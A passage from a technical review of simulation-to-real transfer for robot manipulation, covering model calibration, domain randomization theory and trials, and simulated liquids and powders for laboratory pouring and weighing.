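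I(θ, π) = (1/σ²) E[ Σ ∇f_θ(s, a) ∇f_θ(s, a)ᵀ ]

where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to θ and the sum runs over the time steps. The inverse of this matrix sets a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate, so the exploration policy π minimises the sum of the inverse's diagonal entries. For the steady push, with force as the measurement, every time step contributes the same combination of mass and friction. The matrix then has no inverse, and no amount of repetition separates the two.

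The exploration policy can be learned in a simulator whose parameters are still wrong, because exploration needs less precision than the task. For example, a robot needs to know a ball's mass to hit it to a target, but almost any hit is enough to estimate that mass. Memmel and colleagues therefore trained the exploration policy over randomized parameters, ran it once on the real robot, fitted the simulator to that episode, and trained the task policy in the corrected simulator.

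They tested this on a real arm that had to balance a rod with an unknown weight distribution. The arm succeeded in 6 of 9 attempts, while a policy trained with domain randomization alone succeeded in none of 9. Only 1 of 3 attempts succeeded when the centre of mass was near the middle, where the exploratory movement left the rod's properties ambiguous.

The arm also shot a puck into a target zone on a waxed board in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the other method. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large would appear in about 18% of comparisons between equally good methods. The rod result is much less likely to be due to chance.

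### Learning a correction

Fitting parameters can't repair a model that lacks the relevant physics. A learned residual model adds a correction, usually from a neural network trained on the difference between simulated and real motion:

s_next = f_sim(s, a) + r(s, a)

In examples reviewed by Aljalbout and colleagues, Gruenstein and colleagues used a network to add flexibility and friction missing from an analytical model, and Gao and colleagues trained one to add corrective forces to a simulated soft pneumatic arm. Such a network learns its correction only from the recorded movements. Unlike a friction coefficient, the correction is not constrained by a physical law outside those movements, so one learned from one vial may be meaningless for a larger one.

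Another option is to leave the simulator unchanged and correct the robot's commands. Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*. At each time step, the simulation-trained policy proposes an action, the simulator predicts the resulting state, and a network trained on the real robot chooses the command most likely to reach that state. The network is called an inverse dynamics model because it infers an action from a desired result.

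On a real Fetch arm swinging back and forth against a bungee cord, the average deviation from the simulated path was 3.72%, compared with 4.49% for a conventional controller. The gain is modest and comes from ten trials of a single task. The team measured how closely the arm followed a path and did not test manipulation. The method also depends on the simulated path being worth following. If a real vial tips where the simulated one slides, a better command for the same path doesn't help. And because the method leaves the simulator uncorrected, policies tested in it get the same misleading scores as before.

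### Rebuilding a scene from video

The methods above assume that someone has already built the simulated scene. Real-to-sim methods build it from images. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single video. It estimates depth, finds the objects with a vision-language model, and cuts them out one at a time, filling in the background behind each. Another model turns each cut-out into a three-dimensional shape. The system then places the shapes in the scene, divides them into convex pieces for simulating contact, and lets everything settle in a physics engine.

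The reconstruction takes about five minutes per object. Ranawaka and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.92 for shape, where 1 means the reconstructed and true surfaces match within a set tolerance. Three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.99. An operator also adjusted the scenes for the robot experiments, so those experiments didn't test the fully automatic version.

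The system models physics much less carefully than shapes. It asks the vision-language model for plausible values of mass and friction and measures neither. An image of an amber vial doesn't show whether the vial is full, and friction can't be judged reliably from appearance. Policies trained only on these simulations still reached 99% success at placing a real pot on a stove and 100% at stacking dishes, although the dish policy started from a model that already managed 48%. Such tasks probably tolerate large errors in mass and friction, as the firm grip on the vial did. Scores in these scenes also follow real scores closely, which the section on paired tests examines.

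The method would have other problems in laboratory scenes. It assumes that objects rest on one flat surface, which suits a tidy bench better than a shelf or a stacked instrument. Its default shape generator doesn't support transparent objects, though the system can use another that does.

### New objects, grippers, rooms and worn joints

Some parameters stay valid longer than others. An arm's link masses hardly change, so a new gripper requires refitting only the parameters at the end of the arm. Without that refit, a gripper 0.3 kg heavier, held 0.5 m from a joint, would add about 1.5 N·m of torque that the simulator leaves out, which is more than all the friction in the forearm example.

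Joint friction drifts as the arm wears, so a laboratory could repeat the same movement every morning and compare the torques. If raising the forearm now takes 6.4 N·m and lowering it takes 3.6, gravity still accounts for 5.0 and friction has risen from 1.0 to 1.4. Surface friction can change faster. On Memmel and colleagues' waxed board, each shot moved some of the wax and changed the friction for the next one. A spill or a trace of powder would similarly change the friction on a bench.

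A new room mostly changes the layout and the lighting. In a simulated test by Chebotar and colleagues, moving the cabinet by 15 cm took three cycles of fitting and retraining, and moving it by 22 cm took five. Ranawaka and colleagues prepare for changes by generating "digital cousins", variations on the scene with different objects or layouts. Cousins with different objects raised success on unfamiliar real pots by 50 percentage points. New layouts were harder to handle. When the task was to put away a marker, a policy trained only on the original layout never succeeded on new ones, while one trained on varied layouts succeeded 16% of the time. Changing the physics engine also invalidates a calibration, as the tosses of the acrylic cube showed.

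Consumables are the hardest case for a laboratory because friction depends on both surfaces in contact. A new brand of vial changes the friction with the fingers, the rack and the bench. If a laboratory uses 40 kinds of vial, tube, tip and cap, three real runs for each add up to 120, and these have to be repeated whenever a supplier changes a plastic or a coating.

It makes sense to use calibration runs for steps that the robot can't correct midway, such as a light grip or a single push that has to slide a vial into place. But calibration won't fix a rigid-body simulation of a screw cap or a septum, because adjusting parameters can't add the missing physics.

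## Training over randomized simulations: theory and hardware trials

Calibration adjusts a simulation to match the real robot as closely as possible. Domain randomization doesn't require a close match and instead trains a policy on many varied simulations, in the hope that the real robot will behave like one of them. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for settings such as friction, mass, motor strength, camera position and lighting, usually from ranges an engineer has chosen. The policy has to complete the task without being given these values.

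### The objective and its assumptions

Training looks for the policy with the highest average score over the whole range:

π* = arg max_π E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ J_ξ(π) ]

ξ is one complete set of simulator settings, p(ξ) the distribution they come from, and J_ξ(π) the total reward that policy π can expect under those settings. The argument for the method is that the real robot has settings too, though nobody knows them. If they lie inside the range, a policy that does well across the range should also do well on the bench. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, call this the method's underlying hypothesis.

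Because the objective is an average, a policy can fail in a few simulations and still score well. Even a policy that succeeds in 95% of the range is useless to a laboratory whose bench falls in the other 5%.

The method also assumes that one policy can work across the whole range. Suppose a robot has to lift two kinds of tube out of a rack, each weighing 0.39 N like the vial in the earlier example. The plain tube has a friction coefficient of 0.5 and cracks at 1.5 N. The coated tube is thicker and survives 4 N, but its coefficient is 0.1, so each finger has to press with at least 1.96 N. No single force works for both, but a policy can start with 1 N, which is enough to lift the plain tube, and try again with 2.5 N if the fingers slip. It has to remember the first attempt to work out which system it is in, or it would use 1 N again.

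Memory is less important for handling differences in appearance than differences in motion. Valassakis and colleagues point out that a policy should ignore differences in how a scene looks but adapt to differences in how it moves. A laboratory robot can ignore the colour of the bench, for example, but needs to know whether a tube slips.

### What wide ranges cost

A wider range is more likely to include the real system, but it makes the policy more cautious. According to Valassakis and colleagues, a policy without memory does best to make small movements that it can recover from if something unexpected happens. If tubes have friction coefficients between 0.1 and 0.5, a grip force set in advance has to hold the most slippery tube, so it is five times what the least slippery one needs. If the range is too wide, the policy may not learn the task at all, as with the randomly placed cabinet in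 the calibration section.

Choosing the ranges also takes work. Valassakis and colleagues had between 31 and 67 settings to randomize, depending on the task. Some combinations made the simulation behave badly enough to spoil training, and the effect of each setting depended on all the others. They complain that published reports of success understate this effort. Engineers often try a policy on the real robot, adjust the ranges and retrain. Even zero-shot transfer can therefore depend on real trials, although the policy never trains on data from them.

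### Exploiting simulator errors

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, favoring whatever behavior earns more reward. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) note in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* that such policies tend to exploit quirks of the simulator to do things that are impossible in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues add that transferring one of these policies to a real robot can endanger the robot and people nearby.

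Randomization removes tricks that depend on exact values. A policy that can balance a flask on one fingertip only at a friction coefficient of 0.40 will drop it at 0.35 and lose reward. But randomization does not remove errors that are present at every setting. For example, the friction pyramid described earlier makes friction stronger in the same directions whatever the coefficient. A policy that learned to use those directions would succeed in every randomized simulation and could still fail on the bench. Training in a second engine with a round friction cone would penalise this trick, but adding more friction values in the first engine would not.

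### What the formal bounds guarantee

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved limits on how badly a randomized policy can do. They model the simulator as a set of M possible systems, one of which is the real one, and define the policy's shortfall as

Gap(π) = V*_real − V^π_real

V^π_real is the total reward that the policy earns on the real system over H steps, and V*_real is what the best possible policy would earn there. The shortfall compares these two real-system scores, whereas the performance gap involves a simulated score. If each step earns at most one point, the shortfall can't exceed H.

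The proof starts with a reference policy whose shortfall is at most C in each of the M systems. The randomized policy has the highest average score, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its total shortfall is at most M × C. Because shortfalls are never negative, its shortfall in the real system can't exceed that total. The proof also requires such a reference policy to exist. When the systems are easy to tell apart, a policy can try a few informative actions, rule out the systems that don't fit, and then act optimally, like the robot that lifts the tube gently first.

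| Set of simulated systems | Bound on the shortfall over H steps |
|---|---|
| M systems, all clearly distinguishable | Grows only with powers of log H |
| M systems, some nearly identical | About D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many, varying smoothly near the real one | Grows with √H (up to logarithms), divided by the chance of drawing a system close to the real one, plus a small error |

D is the largest expected number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every policy has a shortfall of at least the order of √(DMH). Their bounds rely on the policy having memory, because a policy that cannot identify its system may lose a fixed amount at every step.

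The bound for infinitely many systems weakens as the ranges widen, because fewer draws land close to the real system. If "close" means within a window that covers a tenth of the range for each setting, then one draw in a hundred is close with two settings. With ten settings, it is one in ten billion, and the bound is almost uninformative.

The bounds are also loose for short tasks. If M = 10, D = 10 and we ignore the unknown constant factor, the second bound drops below the worst possible shortfall only after about 1.7 million steps. At 25 decisions per second, that is more than 18 hours of continuous work. The theory therefore explains why randomization can work, but a laboratory can't use it to predict a success rate.

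The bound's assumptions matter more than its constants. The real system has to be in the set, and training has to find the best policy for the set. D also has to be finite, so the robot must be able to undo anything it does. That is reasonable for moving an arm, but no action restores a cracked flask or a titration that has passed its endpoint. Chen and colleagues show that, without this assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. In the two-tube example, the robot can safely tell the tubes apart with a gentle lift. If it could do so only by squeezing until one cracked, memory would not help.

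Later theory has kept some of these restrictions. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), which analyses randomization ranges fitted to recorded data, still assumes that the real system is in the simulated set. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the bounds its authors know of require a finite list of actions, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

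### Early trials on hardware

Some early trials randomized only what the robot sees. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to find simple shapes on a table from one camera image. They made the simulated images deliberately unrealistic, with random colours, gradients and checks on every surface. They also varied the lights, the camera and the number of irrelevant objects. The network's average error in locating objects was about 1.5 cm on 480 real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones.

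A Fetch robot then used two of these detectors to pick up objects in clutter and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts. Ordinary planning software moved the arm, so the trial tested vision, not learned movement. An error of 1.5 cm is small enough for grasping a block but 30 times the half-millimetre clearance of the tube rack discussed earlier.

Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization one at a time. Without irrelevant objects in training, the average error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. Added image noise made almost no difference.

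Peng and colleagues randomized the physics instead. A Fetch arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target, using a motion-capture system to locate the puck. They did little calibration and varied 95 settings over wide ranges, including puck friction from 0.1 to 5 and the mass of each arm link from a quarter to four times its normal value.

| Policy | Success in randomized simulations | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
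|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, given the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, without memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, without memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly helps, but the benefit of memory is less certain. With this few attempts, two equally good policies would show a gap as large as the one between 89% and 67% in about 17% of comparisons.

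Peng and colleagues then held individual settings fixed during training. Success on the real arm fell to 29% without random variation in the time between actions, 25% without sensor noise, 48% with fixed puck friction and 64% with fixed link masses. Timing and noise therefore seemed to matter more than friction or mass, though each figure comes from 12 to 27 attempts. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to concentrate on friction and leave out variation in timing when preparing a simulator.

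Valassakis and colleagues tested whether randomizing so many settings was necessary. They compared several methods on real reaching, pushing and sliding tasks, allowing at most two rounds of adjustment after training. One method kept the physical settings fixed and applied small random forces to the simulated robot and objects at every time step. It required choosing only 7 to 13 settings, and it did at least as well as full randomization or policies with memory. This result fits poorly with the theory, in which memory is essential. Feedback may have been enough for these tasks, since a robot that can see its puck drifting can correct the push without knowing why it drifts.

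The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's control policy and vision system only in simulation. Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with narrow ranges for the simulation parameters and widens them as the policy succeeds, so engineers don't have to choose the final ranges by hand. Policies with memory showed signs of adapting to the real hand.

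OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 face turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26. If every turn were equally reliable, these rates would imply about 97% and 94% success per turn, including any repositioning of the cube between turns. This was one of the most impressive transfers from simulation, yet at roughly that reliability per step, a robot would complete a 20-step protocol about a third of the time, as calculated earlier.

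### The 2026 study with over 10,000 real trials

Most of these early studies changed many things at once or made only a few dozen attempts. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of individual factors in more than 10,000 real trials. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, only in RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator with the basket error described earlier. The model learned to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations for each task and training condition.

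A real two-armed robot then attempted five tasks: clicking a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls, and picking up a bottle with each arm. The team changed the tablecloth, the lighting, the clutter, and the objects and their positions. The table below gives the real robot's success rates, averaged over the five tasks.

| Training in simulation | Real success rate |
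|---|---|
| No randomization | 7.2% |
| Only irrelevant objects randomized | 8.4% |
| Only lighting randomized | 12.9% |
| Only background randomized | 15.4% |
| Only camera position randomized | 20.8% |
| Only table height randomized | 26.6% |
| All five randomized | 37.8% |
| All five, with low-quality rendering | 15.2% |
| All five, with medium-quality rendering | 30.2% |
| All five, with extreme physics | 30.1% |
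| Reinforcement learning, no randomization | 33.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, randomized | 42.8% |

Table height was the most effective single factor to randomize, even though it varied by only 3 cm in either direction. The camera moved by at most 1 cm. Jin and colleagues suggest that these changes strengthen the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. A policy trained at many heights has to use its visual input because it can't succeed by repeating almost the same reach each time, as it could at a single height.

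Changing the camera position at every simulation step, instead of once per episode, added about 6 percentage points, as did changing the background at every step. Doing the same with lighting added less than 1 point.

Rendering quality also made a large difference. With all five factors randomized, success rose from 15.2% with the simplest renderer to 37.8% with the best one, which traces the paths of light rays. Jin and colleagues call the gain beyond medium quality marginal, but their results are less clear, since success on the cup task rose from 23% to 41%.

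This complicates the older view that randomization makes realism unnecessary. Tobin and colleagues succeeded with crude images, and *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported a broad consensus that more accurate simulators alone would not close the reality gap. Jin and colleagues' results fit that consensus, because they used their best renderer together with randomization. But a vision-language-action model learning a whole movement from 100 demonstrations seems to need better images than a network that only locates a block.

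Physics appears to matter least, with a drop of about 8 points, but the test was unusual. The team reduced friction from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s², and made objects slightly bouncy. The two reductions partly cancel in a slow lift, which requires only about 2.5 times the normal grip force. The model was also imitating recorded movements, so it never had to learn by trial and error what friction allows.

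Losses were larger than average on the tasks that depend most on a firm hold. Success fell from 11.5% to 2.7% with the hammer and from 23.8% to 11.9% with the bottles. None of the five tasks involved a tight fit or a fragile object, so the result is weak evidence about putting tubes into racks.

Reinforcement learning started from a separate imitation policy, trained without randomization, that succeeded in 5.6% of real attempts. Reinforcement learning in simulation raised this to 33.4%, and to 42.8% when the simulations were randomized. This was the largest gain from any single change, but the team also changed how the model outputs its actions, so the comparison with the other results isn't exact.

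Scores in simulation rose even more. In simulated tests with unfamiliar conditions, the best policy succeeded 70.8% of the time, 28 points above its real score. The gap was 15 points for the imitation policy with all five factors randomized. With the hammer, the best policy scored 72% in simulation and 16.2% in reality. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only there, so a plausible cause of the wider gap is that the policy learned to exploit simulator errors. Jin and colleagues did not test for this.

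Clutter lowered success more than any other change in the real tests. With all five factors randomized in training, the imitation policy's average success rate was 50% in the basic scene and 24% with irrelevant objects on the table. It never hit the block with the hammer in 60 cluttered attempts. Training with clutter alone hardly helped, so keeping the bench tidy may be easier than widening the range of randomization.

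### Laboratory conditions inside and outside the range

None of these trials used laboratory equipment, so any implications for laboratory robots are inferred. A randomization range can cover a condition if the simulator has a setting for it.

| Condition | Can a range cover it? |
|---|---|
| Bench height, camera position, lighting, label colours | Yes, all are ordinary settings |
| Friction and mass of sealed, dry vials | Yes, though a wide range makes the grip more cautious |
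| Sensor noise and delays between actions | Yes, if the simulator includes them |
| Worn joints | Partly: friction and damping yes, but slack in the gears often has no setting |
| Wet glass sticking to the bench | Only if the simulator includes a force that pulls surfaces together |
| A needle piercing a septum | Not if bodies cannot tear |
| A hanging drop or a foaming sample | Not in a simulator without fluids |

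A policy can sometimes succeed even when its simulator omits a physical effect. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of potato chips, which their rigid-body simulator did not represent, to the bottom of their puck, and the policy still succeeded 91% of the time. The packet lowered the friction, and the policy had already trained with low friction. Similarly, liquid sloshing in a closed bottle pushes on the gripper, and a policy that has learned to resist random pushes may cope with mild sloshing.

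Random pushes can't substitute for an effect missing from the simulator when the outcome depends on that effect. A robot dispensing one drop needs to learn when the drop detaches, and random pushes on the pipette provide no information about that. Varying the viscosity doesn't help either if the simulator doesn't model liquid. The transfer experiments with liquids and soft objects test simulators that do model these materials.

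A laboratory can partly check its randomization ranges before training. Valassakis and colleagues ran a simple scripted movement several times on the real robot, repeated it in randomized simulations, and compared the paths. If the real paths lie within the simulated spread, the ranges cover that movement. If they lie outside and no reasonable change to the settings brings them in, the simulator is probably missing some physics, and widening the ranges further would mostly make the policy more conservative.

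## Transfer experiments with liquids and powders

Many robotics simulators, including PyBullet, MuJoCo and Isaac Gym, do not support liquid manipulation, according to *SCOOP'D* (2025), a study of robots that scoop mixtures of liquid and solids. Researchers who want to simulate a robot pouring or weighing liquids therefore have to add a fluid model, and each kind of fluid model leaves out some of the physics.

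### How simulators represent a fluid

Particle methods divide a liquid into thousands of small blobs. In smoothed particle hydrodynamics (SPH), the simulator estimates the density around particle i by adding up the masses of its neighbours, with more weight on the closer ones:

ρ_i = Σ_j m_j W(|r_i − r_j|, h)

Here r is a particle's position, m its mass, and W a weighting function that falls to zero at distance h. The pressure depends on how far this density departs from the liquid's normal density ρ₀:

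p_i = c² (ρ_i − ρ₀)

The constant c² sets how strongly crowded particles push each other apart, and so how strongly the liquid resists compression. *Reasoning About Liquids via Closed-Loop Simulation* (Schenck and Fox, 2017) adds gravity, viscosity and a surface tension that pulls the outermost particles inwards. At each step, the simulator sums these forces and updates every particle's velocity and position.

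Position-based fluids avoid computing most of these forces. The simulator moves each particle along its current velocity, shifts the particles until the density is close to normal everywhere, and then calculates new velocities from the distances moved. This method stays stable over long time steps, which makes it fast, but settings such as stickiness no longer match measurable properties. Isaac Sim uses it for both liquids and powders. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated chemistry laboratory on Isaac Sim.

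The material point method also uses particles, but transfers their mass and momentum to a background grid at each step. The simulator computes the forces on the grid and transfers the resulting motion back to the particles. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, the robot manipulation benchmark ManiSkill2 uses this method for pouring. A pour succeeds in the benchmark if the liquid level ends within 4 mm of the target and fewer than 100 particles spill.

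Pure grid methods track the flow between fixed cells and use no particles. They suit a full pipe better than a thin stream crossing a mostly empty bench. A 30 cm cube divided into 1 mm cells has 27 million cells, nearly all containing air, and halving the cell size multiplies that number by eight. Schenck and Fox chose SPH for this reason.

Some researchers avoid simulating the fluid while the robot is working. In *Feedback Motion Planning for Liquid Pouring Using Supervised Learning*, Pan and Manocha (2016) trained a small neural network on successful simulated pours to predict where the stream leaves the container's lip, how fast and in what quantity. A planner then moves the container so that the predicted path of the stream ends in the middle of the target. Each decision takes less than 10 milliseconds on one processor core, but Pan and Manocha tested the method only in simulation.

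The models that need the least computation are simple rules, such as the tilt check that *LabUtopia* (2025) uses for pouring. In MATTERIX, a liquid handler can draw up liquid whenever its pipette tip is inside the solution. This rule checks that the robot has the steps in the right order, but it doesn't simulate drops left hanging from the tip.

### Why a millilitre behaves differently from a cupful

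Gravity dominates the motion of water in a cup, whereas surface tension dominates in a narrow tube. The Bond number compares the two:

Bo = ρ g L² / σ

ρ is the liquid's density, g the acceleration due to gravity, σ the surface tension and L a typical length, here the radius of the opening. For water at room temperature, σ is about 0.072 N/m.

| Opening | Radius | Bond number |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking cup | 40 mm | 218 |
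| Neck of a vial | 8 mm | 8.7 |
| Narrow tube | 2 mm | 0.55 |
| Pipette tip | 0.25 mm | 0.0085 |

A millilitre of water fills about 8 cm of a tube with a 4 mm bore. If the tube is closed at one end and the robot turns it upside down, the water stays in, because it can only leave if air gets past it, and a bubble cannot rise through a sealed vertical tube when the Bond number is below about 0.84. The same movement empties a cup. In a simulator without surface tension, the tube empties too, so a policy trained there could learn to transfer the sample by tipping and then get nothing out on a real robot.

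Surface tension also sets the size of drops. A pipette tip with a rim 0.5 mm in radius can hold up to 2π × 0.0005 × 0.072 = 0.00023 N of water, or about 23 microlitres. A 10-microlitre dose therefore hangs from the tip until the robot touches it to the vessel wall. Ethanol has less than a third of water's surface tension, so its drops are much smaller.

Other effects depend on the container or the conditions. Wetting, the attraction between a liquid and a solid surface, leaves a film on the glass and makes a stream cling to the lip. Schenck and Fox's simulator leaves out this force and uses a single viscosity, although water at 60 °C is only about half as viscous as at 20 °C. Air also affects pouring, and a full bottle glugs as bubbles enter it. Pan and Manocha describe the liquid by the height of its surface, which cannot represent bubbles inside it, so they limited their training examples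 to smooth flow.

Aggarwal and Welleck's wine-pouring simulation includes wetting, trapped air and glugging. It models the wine in a 75 cl bottle as 93,750 particles, each 2 mm wide and representing 8 microlitres. This resolution is fine enough for a glass of wine, but only two particles fit side by side in the narrow tube, and a 10-microlitre dose is little more than one particle.

### Using a camera to correct the simulated liquid

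Schenck and Fox measured how much a simulated liquid differs from a real one. Their robot poured heated water from a cup or a bottle along a fixed path while a thermal camera recorded where the water was. They searched for the simulator settings that best matched their recordings, then compared the image areas covered by the simulated and real water, dividing the overlap by the total area covered by either.

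The overlap averaged 66% when the simulation ran without correction, and only 36% when the container started 30% full. The better of the two correction methods used the camera image to pull simulated particles towards the observed water. This raised the average overlap to 78%, and to 67% for containers that started 30% full. Small amounts of liquid were therefore the hardest to simulate, even though they were far larger than the millilitre volumes handled in laboratories.

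The correction made the simulation match what had happened more closely, and the robot could use it to infer things it couldn't see. In all five tests, the corrected simulation identified the right blockage in a T-shaped pipe from the water flowing out. The uncorrected simulation did so in four. But the robot's wrist followed the same path regardless of the camera images, so these results don't measure how accurately a robot can pour.

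### Pouring experiments

Darvish and colleagues tested how well a simulated pour predicts a real one. They scripted a pour in the MATTERIX simulator and ran it ten times on a real arm. A camera located the beaker, and a scale weighed the poured liquid but did not guide the arm. One pour failed because the robot misjudged the beaker's position and gripped it badly. The real robot poured 59.6 ± 7.9 mL from a beaker holding about 102 mL, compared with 61.3 ± 4.4 mL from 100 mL in simulation.

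The averages agree well, but the real pours varied nearly twice as much as the simulated ones. If both sets followed a bell curve centred on 60 mL, with these spreads as standard deviations, 83% of simulated pours but only 55% of real ones would be within 10% of that volume. Ten pours are too few to measure the spread precisely. Even so, a laboratory that relied on the simulated variation would probably expect more consistent pours than it would get.

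Feedback on the amount poured can make a robot much more accurate, even without a fluid simulator. Huang, Wilches and Sun (2020), in *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization*, trained a network on recordings of people pouring water. If a person aimed for 150 mL but poured 165 mL, the researchers labelled the recording as a successful pour of 165 mL, so inaccurate pours were still usable. When the robot poured, a force sensor under the receiving container measured the amount 60 times a second.

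The robot's average error was 3.7 mL with a cup from the training set and between 4.1 and 12.4 mL with four similar containers. People pouring from the training cup were off by 12.4 mL on average. With a wine bottle, the robot overpoured every time, and its error rose to 51 mL. After 36 practice pours, its error with the bottle fell to 15.8 mL, but the retrained network was then off by 31.9 mL with the original cup. The force sensor also limited accuracy, since its reading could be wrong by the equivalent of about 5 mL.

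In earlier tests by the same group, much of the accuracy came from pouring slowly. A simple controller tipped the cup at a constant speed until the sensor showed the target amount, then tipped it back. Its average error was 33.5 mL at 20 degrees per second and 4.5 mL at 5 degrees per second. At the slower speed, it did better than a more elaborate controller that used a learned model of the pour, which had an error of 7.3 mL. Less liquid is still leaving the cup when a slow pour stops, so there is less overshoot to predict.

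Huang and colleagues also cite a policy that other researchers trained in simulation and transferred to a real robot. Its average error was about 20 mL over 40 pours, with a camera measuring the liquid level. The two studies used different containers and sensors, so the comparison doesn't show that simulation caused the larger error. *The Sound of Simulation* (2025) adds generated audio to simulated training so a policy can use sound as well as images. Its tests include coffee, sake and soda, in containers of 216 to 500 mL.

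A laboratory robot may have no scale under every vessel. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowVLA*, therefore used a scale only to collect training data and check results. During a pour, their network estimates the mass transferred from cameras, joint positions and a force sensor in the wrist. The robot starts to turn the container upright when

M + T ≥ g

where M is the estimated mass already poured, T the predicted mass that will still flow out while the container turns, and g the target. In the training pours, T was typically about 5 g. Without this prediction, the average error rose from 13.1 to 19.1 g.

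The training used people's teleoperated demonstrations and no simulator. With water from a coffee pot, the average errors in completed attempts were 7.0 g for a 100 g target, 13.8 g for 200 g and 18.7 g for 300 g. Over all attempts, including those in which the robot failed to grasp the pot, 53.7% finished within 10% of the target. Other combinations of container and liquid each needed a separately trained model. The error was 34.5 g for a 200 g target with a wide-mouthed kettle, and 4.2 g for a 50 g target with cooking oil from a dispenser.

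In a control test, the robot replayed recorded movements and stopped pouring when the load on its wrist had fallen by a set amount. The average error was 95.6 g when the team treated the drop in load as the mass poured, and 19.9 g after they calibrated it against the scale. A wrist force sensor also registers sloshing, arm movement and the changing angle of the pot, so it measures the poured amount less directly than a scale does.

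### Weighing powders

Powders have no surface tension, but their grains rub, stick and clump. Simulating every grain is too slow for training, so researchers use fewer, larger ones. *FLIP* (Radulov, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used identical spheres 0.22 to 0.32 mm across, each weighing 13 to 16.5 micrograms, so a 15 mg dose is about a thousand spheres. It also replaced the simulated vial with a box because the vial's detailed shape caused collision errors.

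Because of these simplifications, the simulated friction and stickiness cannot be taken from measurements of real grains. The team instead matched the angle of repose, the steepness of the pile that forms when a powder falls through a funnel. For a pile of height h and base diameter d, the angle θ is given by tan θ = 2h/d. Sand settled at about 28° and sodium bicarbonate at about 43°, so a sand pile 10 cm across is 2.7 cm high and a bicarbonate pile 4.7 cm. An automatic search adjusted nine simulator settings until the simulated pile's angle was within 1.5° of the real one. Many combinations of settings met this tolerance, and the team trained on several for each powder.

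The policy controlled a spoon above a vial on a balance. At each step, it received the mass dispensed so far, the target mass and the spoon's angle, and chose how far to tilt and shake the spoon. Training covered powders that behaved like sand, sugar and salt. The team then ran the policy on a real arm, without further training, on those three powders and two stickier ones, with targets of 15 and 20 mg.

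| Training in simulation | Average real error |
|---|---|
| Wide randomization of all settings | 6.1 mg |
| Settings matched to real piles, random order | 3.9 mg |
| Matched settings, free-flowing powders first | 2.1 mg |
| Matched settings, sticky powders first | 8.2 mg |

All four policies used the same balance, so the differences come from how the team trained them in simulation. Matching the piles helped, but the order of training mattered at least as much. With the order reversed, the policy trained on matched settings did worse than the one trained on wide randomization. The advantage of matching also depends partly on the 20 mg salt case, where the policy trained on wide randomization was off by 16.5 mg. Without that case, its average error is 5.0 mg, compared with 3.8 mg for matched settings in random order. The team tested only the best policy from each training method, so some of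 the difference may be due to luck in training.

According to *FLIP*, an earlier study by Kadokawa, Hamaya and Tanaka (2023) achieved sub-milligram accuracy after training with domain randomization. The randomized policy in *FLIP*, which was meant to be comparable, had an error of about 2 mg even with sand, its easiest powder. Differences in equipment or training details may explain part of the gap, so comparing milligram figures across laboratories is risky.

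The group also optimised the spoon in *Tool-Policy Co-Design for Powder Weighing in Laboratory Automation* (Radulov, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They varied its depth, its width and the height of 14 small spikes along its rim, and trained a policy for each design. They 3D-printed selected designs and tested them on a real arm with a target of 15 mg. For free-flowing powders, the best spoon's average error was 0.92 mg in simulation and 0.81 mg in reality, compared with 1.93 mg in reality for a standard spoon.

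The simulator was less reliable across a wider set of nine spoons. Its predictions of the average error on free-flowing powders were off by a mean of 1.8 mg, almost as much as the standard spoon's error itself. It still correctly identified the best and worst of the nine, so it was useful for choosing a design to print.

The predictions were worse for sticky powders, which the team left out of the simulation because modelling their clumping would take too much computing. With these powders included, the average prediction was off by 4.2 mg. For flour, even the best spoon was off by 7.7 mg, about half the target. Many powders absorb moisture from the air, which can make some of them sticky, so a policy that works on a dry day could fail on a humid one.

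Mechanical design can also make dispensing easier to control. *SCU-Hand with Integrated Single-Sheet Valve* (Takahashi and Nakajima, 2025) describes a soft, cone-shaped robot hand with a valve at its tip. For targets from 20 mg to 3 g, 80% of trials were within 2 mg of the target, and the largest error was about 20 mg. The powders included titanium dioxide and glass beads.

In 2022, Pizzuto, Wang and colleagues studied robotic scraping of powder from the inside of a vial. A balance under the vial is little help here because its reading barely changes when the scraper loosens a crust that stays inside, so the robot would have to judge its progress by sight or touch. Contact between the scraper and the glass also matters, so the problems with friction and thin walls from the comparison of physics engines apply.

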